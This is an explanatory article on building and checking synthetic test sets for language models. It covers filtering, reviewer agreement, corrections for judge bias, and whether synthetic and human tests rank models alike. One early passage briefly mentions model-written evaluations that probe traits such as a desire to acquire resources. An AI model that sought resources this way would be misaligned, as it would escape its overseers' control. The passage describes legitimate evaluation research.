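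The reference answer is wrong whenever the generator ignores its instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best method scored 0.89 at identifying a document's subject but only 0.26 at identifying which of 133 genres it belonged to. The scores alone don't show whether genre is hard to recognise or the documents are poor examples of the genres the program requested.

An influential early example is Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez and colleagues used models to produce 154 datasets. Many test for traits such as a desire to acquire resources. One model wrote statements, each labeled by whether someone with the trait would agree with it, and another model filtered out those that didn't fit their labels. The researchers then asked the model being tested whether it would say each statement. Human raters agreed with 90–100% of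 the labels, which shows that the statements matched the traits, but not that a model that claims to want more resources would act to get them. Rating statements one at a time also doesn't reveal whether a dataset repeats the same few ideas.

The least reliable method is to have a model write both the question and the answer from a list of topics. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each generator received a summary of a field's topics and terms, with quotas for topic, question format and five levels of difficulty. After each batch, the system counted the missing items and requested more. The generators had no source passage for their answers, so the researchers had a panel of at least ten models attempt every question, then used the results and a judge to find ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. They kept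 14,893 of 16,669 items.

### What the filters lose

Every filter also discards some useful items. The citation check in *YourBench* favours answers that appear almost word for word in the text, and it can reject a correct answer because the generator copied the quotation badly.

Answerability checks often rely on round-trip consistency. A second model receives the question and the passage, but not the reference answer, and the item stays in the test only if the two answers match. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer. If the second model answers 80% of the sound items correctly and repeats the mistake in 10% of the faulty ones, 730 items remain, 10 of them faulty, so the error rate drops from 10% to 1.4%. But the filter also removes 180 sound items, which are probably harder than average. The second model would also score nearly 100% on the finished test, because the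 test contains only items on which that model's answer matched the reference.

The same check removes questions whose answers aren't in the documents. Real customers ask such questions, and inventing a gift-card policy in response would be a serious fault in an assistant. The company should keep some of these questions and change the reference answer to "the articles do not say".

To find giveaways, developers can ask a model each question without the document and drop the ones it answers correctly. This also removes ordinary questions with predictable answers, such as whether a customer can change their password. A simple search for the answer's wording can be even less precise. Bommarito first rejected any document that used the name of its own category, which flagged 15–20% of documents, mostly by mistake, because an essay about music, for example, is almost certain to use the word "music".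 He then searched only places where the word appeared as a label, such as a heading, which flagged less than 3%.

Removing duplicates discards different wordings of the same question. That makes sense if the company wants to cover many topics, but it needs those wordings to test whether its assistant answers "Can I get my money back?" and "What's your refund policy?" consistently. Deduplication also hides how often a topic came up, which is why *YourBench* weights the remaining questions. But the weights reflect how often the generators produced questions about a topic, which may not match customers' priorities.

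Some items are lost before filtering. One of Bommarito's generators used up its output limit on reasoning in 14.6% of calls and returned no document, mostly when he had asked for a short one. If he hadn't noticed, the collection would have had too few short documents.

The strictest filter in these studies is in Garg and colleagues' system, which requires GPT-4o to solve its own problem and write tests that the solution passes. Only 163 of 997 problems based on LeetCode, a collection of programming puzzles, met this requirement. GPT-4o had solved some of the rejected problems correctly but couldn't work out the exact numbers to put in the tests. Problems that combined many constraints also failed often. A filter like this limits the test to problems the generator can solve and check, which makes it poorly suited to testing a stronger model. Computing answers with Prolog avoids this limit,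 even for questions that need fifteen steps.

### Steering novelty and difficulty

Developers may also want the new items to differ from existing tests. Garg and colleagues measure this by turning each problem into a point, using embeddings, so that similar problems lie close together. If *p*(*x*) is the density of the old problems at point *x* and *q*(*x*) the density of the new ones, then

novelty = ∫ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) d*x*

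This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is large when many new problems lie where old ones are rare. The researchers estimate it from distances between problems, so a set counts as novel if its problems tend to be much further from the nearest old problems than from each other. They also measure diversity with the entropy, −∫ *q*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) d*x*, which is large when the new problems are widely spread. A set of nonsense questions could score well on both measures, because neither depends on the quality of the problems.

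The system writes three candidates at a time and keeps the two least similar to the problems it already has. This increased diversity, but the effect on novelty is unclear because the paper's text reports an increase while its plot captions report a decrease. When the system started from simple exercises, the rule also made the problems easier, with OpenAI's o4-mini solving 77% of them, compared with 70% without the rule. Asking GPT-4o only for harder rewrites reduced o4-mini's score to 63%, but just 219 of 1,007 problems passed the checks.

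A generator's own difficulty rating is weak evidence of how hard an item is. One item from *YourBench* was rated 6 out of 10 for difficulty. The question was how scholarship applicants would receive updates, and the answer was a sentence copied from the application form saying they would hear by email.

Low scores do not prove difficulty either, since models also fail questions that are ambiguous or have wrong reference answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore measured discrimination, the correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the rest of the test. A hard but sound question has positive discrimination, because strong models get it right more often than weak ones. A question with a wrong reference answer may have zero or negative discrimination. Generators that produced more invalid items also tended to produce items with lower discrimination (*r* = −0.62), and the researchers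 suggest that many tests look hard because they are flawed. The idea is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six generators. Without GPT-5 mini, which did best on both measures, it shrinks to about −0.15.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Realism | Trust in the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and programs | Most of the work is in the set-up; further items are almost free | Low: stiff wording and simplified facts | High, though one faulty rule affects many items |
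| Questions from documents | Low: under $2 per subject in the MMLU imitation | Medium: real content, but a model's idea of what people ask | Medium: a real quotation may not support the answer |
| Edits to real items | Requires real items and a search for contradictions | High for small edits | High for small edits; large ones need a new answer and a new check |
| Items from a specification | Low | Varies, and may include combinations that never occur | Low if the model answers from memory; otherwise depends on whether it followed the specification |

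The help-desk company could combine these methods. Templates suit questions about dates and prices, where the assistant must calculate correctly and the wording matters less. Questions generated from documents can cover the rest of the help articles, and a few edited articles can test whether the assistant uses them. Specifications are useful for angry customers and other cases that a generator would never produce from the articles. The company should report results for each method separately, because a pooled score would depend on how many items each method contributed.

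## How are items and reference answers checked, and scores corrected?

Filters leave some faulty items in a finished test set, and the score means little until someone knows how many. Reviewers can find and repair these items. When a judge marks thousands of the target model's answers, it makes too many errors to fix one by one, but a statistical correction can remove most of their effect on the average score.

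### Reviewing a sample

Suppose the help-desk company has generated 5,000 test items. Before anyone reviews them, the company should write down what makes an item valid: a customer could plausibly ask the question, the question doesn't give away its answer, and the reference answer either matches the help articles or states that they don't settle the question. Without written criteria, one reviewer will reject the question about gift cards as unanswerable and another will accept it as a fair test.

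The company then draws 200 items at random from the finished set, rather than taking the first 200, which may all come from the same few articles. If it reviewed only the items its assistant failed, it would find the wrong reference answers that had lowered the assistant's score but miss those that had raised it, so every correction would raise the score.

Two reviewers work separately. Each reads the help article and answers the question before looking at the reference answer, since a fluent wrong answer is easy to approve. Suppose each of them rejects 12 reference answers, but only seven of these are the same. They agree on 190 of the 200 items, or 95%. That is less impressive than it looks, because two people who each rejected 6% of the items at random would agree on about 89%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, allows for this:

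κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.950 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.56

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A middle value like this one often means the specification is vague, so the company should read the ten disputed items and make the specification's wording more precise. A third reviewer looks at all 17 items that at least one person rejected and confirms that 12 reference answers are wrong.

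Correcting those 12 leaves the 4,800 unread items unchanged, and about 290 of them probably have the same problem. The causes of the errors matter more than the individual items. If seven of the 12 errors come from one outdated article, the company can update the article and regenerate every item based on it. If the errors have no common cause, it may need a stricter filter or a full review. Either way, it has to check a new sample afterwards to find out whether the repair worked.

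Letting the generator review its own items would be much cheaper, but the check is weak because whatever led the model to a wrong answer is likely to do so again. Suppose 300 of the 5,000 reference answers are wrong, and on review the generator repeats 80% of those mistakes and contradicts 5% of its correct answers. The check then removes 60 items with wrong answers and 235 with correct ones, lowering the error rate only from 6% to 5.1%. Yet the model confirms 94% of its answers, which looks reassuring to the company. A different model is a better reviewer, though models share many of their errors. Checking answers against the source passage or by running code is better still.

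### What 12 errors in 200 mean

Twelve errors in 200 items put the error rate at 6%, but another random sample would give a somewhat different figure. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits rates close to zero, runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, or roughly 170 to 510 wrong reference answers in the whole set. The usual margin-of-error formula gives 2.7% to 9.3%. That formula fails when reviewers find no errors, because it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval for 0 errors in 200 extends to 1.9%. To halve the width of the interval, the company would have to review about 800 items.

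If 6% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake will score 94%. Given the interval, a perfect model's score lies between 89.8% and 96.5%. An assistant that scores 92% might have several points left to gain, or it might already score higher than a perfect model would, which it can only do by repeating some of the generator's mistakes.

Wrong reference answers can also change which model comes out ahead. If *e* is the share of items with a wrong reference answer, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* how often it gives the same wrong answer as the reference on the faulty ones, then

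score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

With *e* at 6%, a model that gets 95% of the sound items right and never repeats the generator's mistakes scores 89.3%. A model that gets 93% right but repeats half of the mistakes scores 90.4%, about one point higher, even though it is less accurate. This kind of reversal is most likely when a target model is closely related to the generator.

### Correcting a judge's average

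Once the assistant is live, the company wants to know how often it answers real customers correctly. Nobody has time to read every chat, so a judge model does most of the marking. Judges often err more in one direction than the other, and judging more chats does not remove that bias. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) reports that a leading language model marked about 65.5% of 568 conversations from a public safety benchmark as risky, whereas experts had marked 52.5%.

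Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the judge's average error and then subtracts it. Write *f* for the judge's label and *Y* for the human label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With *N* chats that only the judge has marked and *n* that both the judge and people have marked,

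estimate = (mean of *f* on the *N* chats) + (mean of *Y* − *f* on the *n* chats)

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 5,000 chats. On another 200 chats, drawn at random from the same customers, the judge passes 168 (84%) and people pass 154 (77%). The human pass rate is 7 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the 5,000 chats is 86 − 7 = 79%.

The 95% margin of error has one part for each sample:

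margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (*Y* − *f*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*)

The first part is much larger because *n* is small. It depends on how much the gap between human and judge varies from chat to chat, so a judge that is off by the same amount on every chat adds nothing to it. In the example, the judge passes 18 chats that people fail and fails 4 that people pass.

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
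|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 5,000 chats | 86% | ±1.0 |
| People only, 200 chats | 77% | ±5.8 |
| Both combined | 79% | ±4.6 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The combined estimate is higher than the human one because the 200 chats seem to have been slightly harder than usual. The judge passed 84% of them, compared with 86% of the rest.

Many researchers check a judge by reporting its agreement with people and then use its raw scores. Agreement statistics measure how often the judge and people differ, but not whether the differences favour one side. The judge in this example would pass the check because it agrees with people on 178 of 200 chats (a kappa of 0.65, conventionally called "substantial"), yet it overrates the assistant by 7 points. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance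 tests on raw judge scores and found too many false positives. For many agreement statistics on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system shows up as a significant difference.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The benefit of adding a judge can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without it:

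effective sample size = *n* × (variance of the human-only estimate) / (variance of the combined estimate)

In the example this is about 320, so the 5,000 machine labels are worth some 120 extra human ones. A refinement called PPI++ does slightly better by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = (mean of *Y* on *n*) + λ × (mean of *f* on *N* − mean of *f* on *n*)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight here is about 0.74, which moves the estimate to 78.5% and raises the effective sample size to about 350.

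Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derived a rule for planning such studies. When machine labels far outnumber human ones, the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. An *R*² of 0.5 therefore halves the number needed. The judge in the example agrees with people 89% of the time but has an *R*² of only 0.45, because most chats are passes and the two would often agree by chance. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when *R*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge that Merad and colleagues ran on the safety benchmark had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts, so its *R*² of 0.35 falls between the two thresholds.

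The rule gives too high a figure when machine labels are limited. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues with a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels and 1,000 machine labels were worth about 1,100 human labels. The rule gives about 2,600, which would require unlimited machine labels.

Comparing two assistants calls for a different correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studied comparisons of translation systems and showed that the saving in human labels is roughly the squared correlation between how much better people rate system A than system B on each item and how much better the automatic metric rates it. A judge that is good at telling easy questions from hard ones can correlate well with people on each system separately. It would still save few labels in a comparison if it were poor at telling which of two answers to the same question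 is better.

### ARES, an early application

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied prediction-powered inference to assistants that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find, as the help-desk company's does. The system has three stages:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the documents. The system keeps a question only if a search for it returns the original passage as the top result.
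2. The system creates bad examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages or with contradictory answers. It uses the good and bad examples to train three small judges, which decide whether the retrieved passage is relevant, whether the answer sticks to the passage, and whether it addresses the question.
3. The judges mark the output of the assistants under test, and prediction-powered inference corrects the averages with a few hundred human labels.

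The synthetic questions here train the judges and don't replace users' questions in the final score. If they are poor, the judges will be less accurate and the intervals wider, but the correction should still keep the estimate unbiased.

To test the rankings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock assistants for each of six datasets by mixing good and bad passages and answers in known proportions, from 70% to 90% good in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 human labels per dataset, the corrected judges' rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 with the true order. The same judges averaged 0.88 without the correction, and human labels alone averaged 0.83, even with 150 labels per assistant, or 1,350 per dataset.

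Mock errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but the method also did well on ten real assistants, with an average tau of 0.91 for the relevance of passages and 0.97 for the relevance of answers. Although the judge was right only 62.5% of the time on one set of real dialogue answers, the corrected estimate of the share of faithful answers was 47.8%, close to the true share of 45.8%.

The guarantee behind these intervals is a little weaker than it looks, because Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the judge is independent of the human-labelled sample, but ARES also uses that sample to decide when to stop training its judges. The judges also transfer badly to very different material. Judges trained on English questions reached a tau of only 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code. Replacing the human labels with GPT-4's gave worse results, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues say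 at least about 150 human labels are needed.

### When human labels are very few

With very few human labels, adding an automated judge's labels can make the estimate worse. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, used a collection of over 50,000 chatbot answers that people had marked as refusals or not. They repeatedly estimated the refusal rate from a small human-labelled sample and 1,000 machine-labelled answers. PPI++, which combines the two sets of labels, had lower error than the human labels alone on the collection as a whole, but on some chatbots its error was as much as 20% larger.

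The trouble comes from the weight λ, which PPI++ has to estimate from the same few labels. The formula for λ divides by the variance of the judge's verdicts, so the estimate is unstable when the verdicts are nearly all the same. If the judge marks only one of 20 answers as a refusal, that answer largely determines λ.

Eyre and Madras's main remedy, which is based on ridge regression, adds a constant to the divisor. This pulls λ towards zero and the estimate towards the plain human average. On the chatbots where PPI++ did badly, the remedy gave about 10% less error than human labels alone, with the largest gains at around 20 labels. Arawjo's software also shrinks the weight, by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. Merad and colleagues advise using the ordinary interval formula only with about 50 or more labels, and otherwise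 estimating the margin by repeatedly resampling the data.

### Made-up inputs

Prediction-powered inference corrects for errors in machine-made labels but can't correct for made-up inputs. The inputs without human labels must follow the same distribution as the inputs with them (Simeone and Romano, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*). In the example, the 7-point correction reflects the judge's errors on real chats, and the 5,000 other chats are also real.

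Suppose the company replaces those 5,000 chats with 5,000 generated questions that are easier, and the judge passes 93% of the assistant's answers. Subtracting 7 points gives 86%, with a margin of about 4.5 points. If the assistant's true success rate with customers is 79%, the interval does not contain it. The correction accounts for the judge's leniency but not for the generated questions being easier than the customers' questions.

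The company could instead have people label 200 answers to the generated questions. The correction would then be valid, but only for the assistant's score on generated questions. The people would also have to mark the answers against the help articles, because marking them against the generator's reference answers would reproduce any errors in those references.

Several newer methods use synthetic inputs, but all of them also need real data. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, generate each synthetic text from one real text, so that the two are correlated. A human-labelled sample of real texts still determines what the method estimates, and the synthetic texts only make the estimate more precise. Uninformative synthetic texts do not harm the estimate in large samples.

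*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pools real and synthetic data but limits the damage that poor synthetic data can do. The user chooses a target error rate, say 10%, and some slack, say 2 percentage points. Simeone and Romano explain that the resulting range is never narrower than the real data alone would give at a 12% error rate. This limits the risk of being wrong, but also how much good synthetic data can help.

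*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) describes a method that needs no real data from the task at hand. It uses past tasks that have both real and synthetic data, and measures the gap between the two results on each. Suppose a company has launched 19 assistants before, and their real scores ranged from 12 points below their synthetic scores to 2 points above. If a new assistant scores 86% on synthetic questions, a 90% interval for its score on a comparable set of real questions runs from 74% to 88%.

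The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing marks it out as likely to have a larger or smaller gap. A new generator or a new kind of customer could violate this condition. Tan and Zrnic show that moderate violations weaken the guarantee gradually, but the company can't measure the violation without real data from the new task. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) argues that researchers using simulated consumers should diagnose how a synthetic panel differs from real people before they choose a correction.

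Tan and Zrnic tested their method on a US election survey, using GPT-3.5 to imitate respondents who rated social and political groups from 0 to 100. Intervals computed as if the synthetic answers were real contained the true average in 3% of 33 cases. Their method's intervals, calibrated on the previous election's survey, contained it in 97%, but their median width was 30 points, too wide for most purposes. In a test on 73 AI models, the median width was 6.7 points and every interval contained the model's true win rate. That test used real users' prompts with machine-made votes, so it gives no direct evidence about invented questions.

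The method also needs real data from at least 19 past tasks for a 90% interval and at least 39 for a 95% interval. A company launching its first assistant has no such data.

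## Do synthetic tests give the same scores and rankings as real ones?

A company with no past launches can still learn from researchers who gave the same systems both a synthetic test and a human-written one. Systems usually score higher on the synthetic test. The two tests rank the systems similarly in some studies and differently in others.

### Valid items can still be too easy

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo rebuild two demanding reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests whether it can reason about quantities in a passage. Both use small edits to catch models that answer by matching words. In one CondaQA passage, a man named Parsons loses nearly everything in a fire, "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile". If an editor moves the guitar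 to the list of destroyed things, the answer to "Was Parsons able to use his guitar after the fire?" changes from yes to no. A model gets credit for a group of these variants only if it answers all of them correctly.

GPT-4 Turbo did badly with the instructions that the human question writers had received, so the researchers wrote new prompts. They generated eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed a series of filters. One researcher then read a sample of about 100 questions from each test and judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions to be valid.

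Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared generated items with human-written ones and chose whichever followed the test's specification better. They preferred the generated question slightly more often, by 35.5% to 32.3% on CondaQA and 25.0% to 18.8% on DROP, and called the rest ties. For DROP's edits, which add a reasoning step to a question, they preferred the human version by 34.4% to 18.8%. When Gill and colleagues counted only pairs with a valid generated question, the researchers preferred the generated CondaQA question by 53.3% to 20.0%. That count favours the generator because it leaves out flawed generated questions but keeps flawed human ones.

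For the final comparison, the team used only generated items that one researcher had judged valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way. The team tested five models on both versions. The CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, up to 100.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
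|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

All five models scored higher on the generated items on every measure except whole CondaQA bundles. There, Llama's score fell from 51.2% to 36.4% and Qwen's fell by about a point, while the other three models improved.

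Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items have systematic patterns or lack the creativity of the human ones. They also wonder whether their step-by-step prompts made the questions valid but simple. Two other causes are possible. Requiring annotators to agree probably removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. Some of the human-written questions may also be hard because they are flawed, since the 16 researchers judged only 58.1% of those in CondaQA valid.

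*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) found the same gap in assistants much like the help-desk company's. The researchers tested them on four document collections, two from Wikipedia and two from the software company Pega, where staff had kept real queries to internal assistants. For each collection, they used about 100 human questions and 100 that GPT-4o had written from the documents. The assistants consistently did worse on the human questions, which were often general or vague. For example, one person asked "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", but the answer depends on the year. GPT-4o wrote "What award did Ethan Peck win at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival?", which is specific enough that a search engine can easily find the right passage.

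Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, generated questions from documents and had models answer from memory, without seeing the documents. They found that very long questions tended to be easier, and suspect that the extra detail prompts the model to recall the right facts. Length can't fully explain difficulty, though, because the human questions in CondaQA were both longer and harder than the synthetic ones.

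Bommarito directly measured one cause of easy items in his test of sorting library documents. The name of a document's subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of the synthetic documents, compared with 6% of real book passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. Deleting such giveaway words lowered the average score on the synthetic documents by 3.4 points, from 79.8 to 76.4. The average score on the Gutenberg passages was only 43.2, so giveaway words explain little of the gap between the two sets.

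He also trained a simple word-counting classifier on synthetic documents. It scored 88 out of 100 on other synthetic documents, 41 on real catalogue records and 32 on Gutenberg passages. A library that saw only the first score would have greatly overestimated how well the classifier worked on real text. However, a classifier trained on Gutenberg passages scored 51 on other Gutenberg passages and only 21 on the catalogue records, even though people wrote both collections. A score can fail to carry over whenever the test material differs from the material the classifier is used on, even if none of it is synthetic.

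### When the rankings agree

Easy items have little effect on a ranking if every system gains about the same number of points. On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on the real and synthetic versions (Kendall's tau of 1). But on CondaQA, GPT-4o moved from last place to first (tau of −0.2), and on whole CondaQA bundles, Llama dropped from first to last.

Gill and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models. Their evidence for this is rather weak. The bundle percentages imply that each version has only 43 or 44 bundles, so Llama's score fell by six bundles, and chance could explain much of that drop.

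In the study by van Elburg and colleagues, agreement depended on what differed between the assistants. In one experiment, all the assistants used the same language model but retrieved one passage, five, ten, or ten with no minimum standard of relevance. The table gives the average tau between the human and synthetic rankings of these four settings.

| Measure | What it scores | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
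| BLEU | Overlap in wording, with more weight on how much of the answer matches the reference | 0.84 |
| ROUGE | Overlap in wording, with more weight on how much of the reference the answer covers | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning, from embeddings | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Whether relevant passages come first in the search results, according to a judge | 0.08 |

Context precision failed because the passages needed to answer the synthetic questions were too easy to find. The best passage usually came first and was enough to answer the question, so all four settings scored high, with little difference between them. On most of the human sets, one passage was often not enough, and the assistant that retrieved only one scored clearly lower.

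More text generally gave better answers on both kinds of test. A developer might have guessed this without running either, so the good results are less impressive than they look.

In the other experiment, the researchers kept retrieval the same and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the human and synthetic rankings differed substantially, and tau was low or even negative for several combinations of dataset and measure. The researchers point out that different models write in different styles, so a change in the kind of question can favour one over another, whereas assistants that share a model also share a style. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the synthetic questions. But the style of its reference answers can't be the only cause of the disagreement, because the rankings also differed on two measures that don't use reference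 answers.

The human side of this comparison was partly synthetic, because the reference answers for the two Pega collections were an assistant's replies, which experts had checked and edited.

Majurski and Matuszek report much better agreement. They took 100 passages from each of six question-answering collections, had twelve models write new questions from the same passages, and gave the old and new questions to language models of different sizes. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

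ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it usually gives a higher figure for the same pair of rankings. When two neighbours out of four systems swap places, for instance, ρ is 0.8 and tau only 0.67.

With multiple-choice questions from a group of five generators, ρ was 0.97 for each model's average over all six collections, which smooths out much of the noise. The accuracies themselves matched less well, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.75 across the individual collections.

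In this study, Llama 4 Maverick reworded the human-written questions from five of the six collections so that they made sense without the passage, and supplied the wrong options. For example, it turned "What day was the game played on?" into a question that named the Super Bowl, the stadium and the city. This makes the two tests more alike than a synthetic test and an unedited human one would be. Maverick was also the generator whose questions best matched the human ones, perhaps partly because it had reworded the human ones.

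Bommarito tested Majurski and Matuszek's claim on material that no model had reworded. He ranked 24 embedding models by how well they identified a document's subject. The ranking on synthetic data had a ρ of 0.87 with the ranking on Gutenberg passages and 0.77 with the ranking on catalogue records. The rankings on the two real collections had a ρ of 0.96, which is a useful baseline because even two human-written tests rarely produce identical rankings. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 24 models, and the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.96.

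Bommarito ran three further kinds of task on the same subject labels, having decided beforehand that success meant a ρ of at least 0.6 with an interval entirely above zero. All three passed against both collections, with ρ between 0.81 and 0.95. Deleting the giveaway words hardly changed the order of the models, so this flaw raised scores but had little effect on rankings. The results cover only subject labels and fairly small models that don't write answers, so they may not carry over to chatbots.

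### What separates the successes from the failures

Whether two tests rank systems the same way probably depends most on how far apart the systems are in quality. Suppose two assistants would answer 80% and 60% of customers' questions correctly. Two separate sets of 100 questions will almost always both rank the better one first. If the true rates are 80% and 78%, the two sets will agree on the winner hardly more often than they would by chance, even if people wrote both sets.

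The studies fit this pattern. The five models' scores on the human-written DROP items spanned 24 points, and the synthetic items ranked the models in the same order. On CondaQA, where the scores spanned 11 points, the order changed. When Bommarito left out three weak models, the lowest of his eight correlations was 0.66, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.93. In an early run with nine of his models, all small, two of his own tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which misled him about how well they agreed. The correlation for the full set was 0.82.

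*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) is another example, although it compares automatic scores with a person's judgement rather than comparing two sets of questions. A native Khmer speaker ranked six models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The automatic score agreed with the speaker 97.4% of the time when a leading model was paired with a small one, and 59.8% of the time when both were leading models, where guessing would give 50%. The speaker was one of the researchers and the only rater, so some of the disagreement may reflect one person's taste.

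The kind of task also matters. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) had six models generate tests for three tasks and then take them. On intent classification, which means working out what a user wants, the synthetic rankings had an average ρ of 0.94 with the real ones on both datasets. Agreement varied more on entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and classifying what they refer to. For texts about politics, ρ was 0.94 on the type of entity but only 0.20 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct names. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity. Some of the variation may be noise, since the study used only six models and 200 examples per dataset. All six models are now obsolete.

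Their figures also show that a synthetic test can match the real one on rankings but not on scores, or the reverse. On one intent dataset of flight information requests, the models' real and synthetic scores typically differed by about 24 points, yet the rankings almost matched. On entity recognition in texts about literature, the scores typically differed by less than 7 points, but ρ was only 0.60 on the measure for partly correct names. So even if a few systems get similar real and synthetic scores, a company can't assume that the synthetic test will rank others correctly.

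Grounding the questions in documents is neither necessary nor sufficient for the rankings to agree. Bommarito's documents were generated from written specifications with no source text, and his synthetic rankings agreed fairly well with the real ones. The generators in the other two studies had source passages, but the synthetic and real rankings of answering models often disagreed. Grounding does help when only the generator sees the passage, because it can then write questions that it couldn't answer from memory and so test models as capable as itself. Majurski and Matuszek rely on this advantage, which disappears if the target model sees the passage too, as it did in the CondaQA, DROP and Pega tests. Whether the target model saw the passage may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The help-desk company can't count on this advantage either, because its assistant searches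 the same articles that the generator used.

ρ varied widely with the choice of generator, even when the passages stayed the same. On multiple-choice questions, it rose from 0.64 with the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.96 with the largest, and from 0.61 with the smallest Llama model to 0.97 with Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 reached 0.92, but GPT-4.1 mini reached only 0.56 because it wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%. Microsoft's phi-4 often added irrelevant material that wasn't in the passage, and its open-ended questions produced a ρ of 0.18.

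These differences seem to have more to do with capability than with age. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which wrote the tests with the worst rankings, are far behind the best models of late 2026, and a current generator would probably write fewer invalid questions. It is less clear whether it would write harder ones, since GPT-4 Turbo's questions were easy even after people had removed the invalid ones. The target models have also improved, so new questions would have to be harder to challenge them as much.

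Mixing generators is a sensible precaution, which Maheshwari and colleagues also recommend, but it would not have made a comparison between two nearly equal models reliable. The help-desk company can use a synthetic test to reject a much weaker model with some confidence. To choose between two good models, it needs many questions from real customers.

### Patient records and small groups

The studies so far treat the human-written test as the standard. With patient records, the real test may be the weak one, because it includes too few patients from some groups. Suppose a hospital uses 2,000 records to test a model that predicts complications, and only ten belong to older patients from a particular minority. If the model is correct for 80% of such patients, the 95% margin of error on ten records is about 25 percentage points either way, so the result is very weak evidence of how well the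 model works for that group.

An early case for filling this gap with synthetic records came from van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* Their method, 3S-Testing, has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the real test records.
2. Have it generate a large number of records with the characteristics of the small group.
3. Run the prediction model on those records and score it.

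Synthetic records can help even though the generator has data on only the same ten patients from the small group, because it also learns from the other 1,990 records. For instance, it can learn how blood pressure relates to complications and apply that pattern to the small group. This makes the estimate less noisy, but the estimate may be wrong if the group differs from everyone else. That is a serious weakness in a fairness check, where the hospital may be looking for exactly that kind of difference.

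In tests on five medical and financial datasets, van Breugel and colleagues measured error against a much larger set of real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error in the model's estimated performance was 11.9 points with synthetic records and 20.3 with the real test records alone. This is a clear improvement, but an error of 12 points could still make a model that is right 80% of the time appear to be right 68% or 92% of the time.

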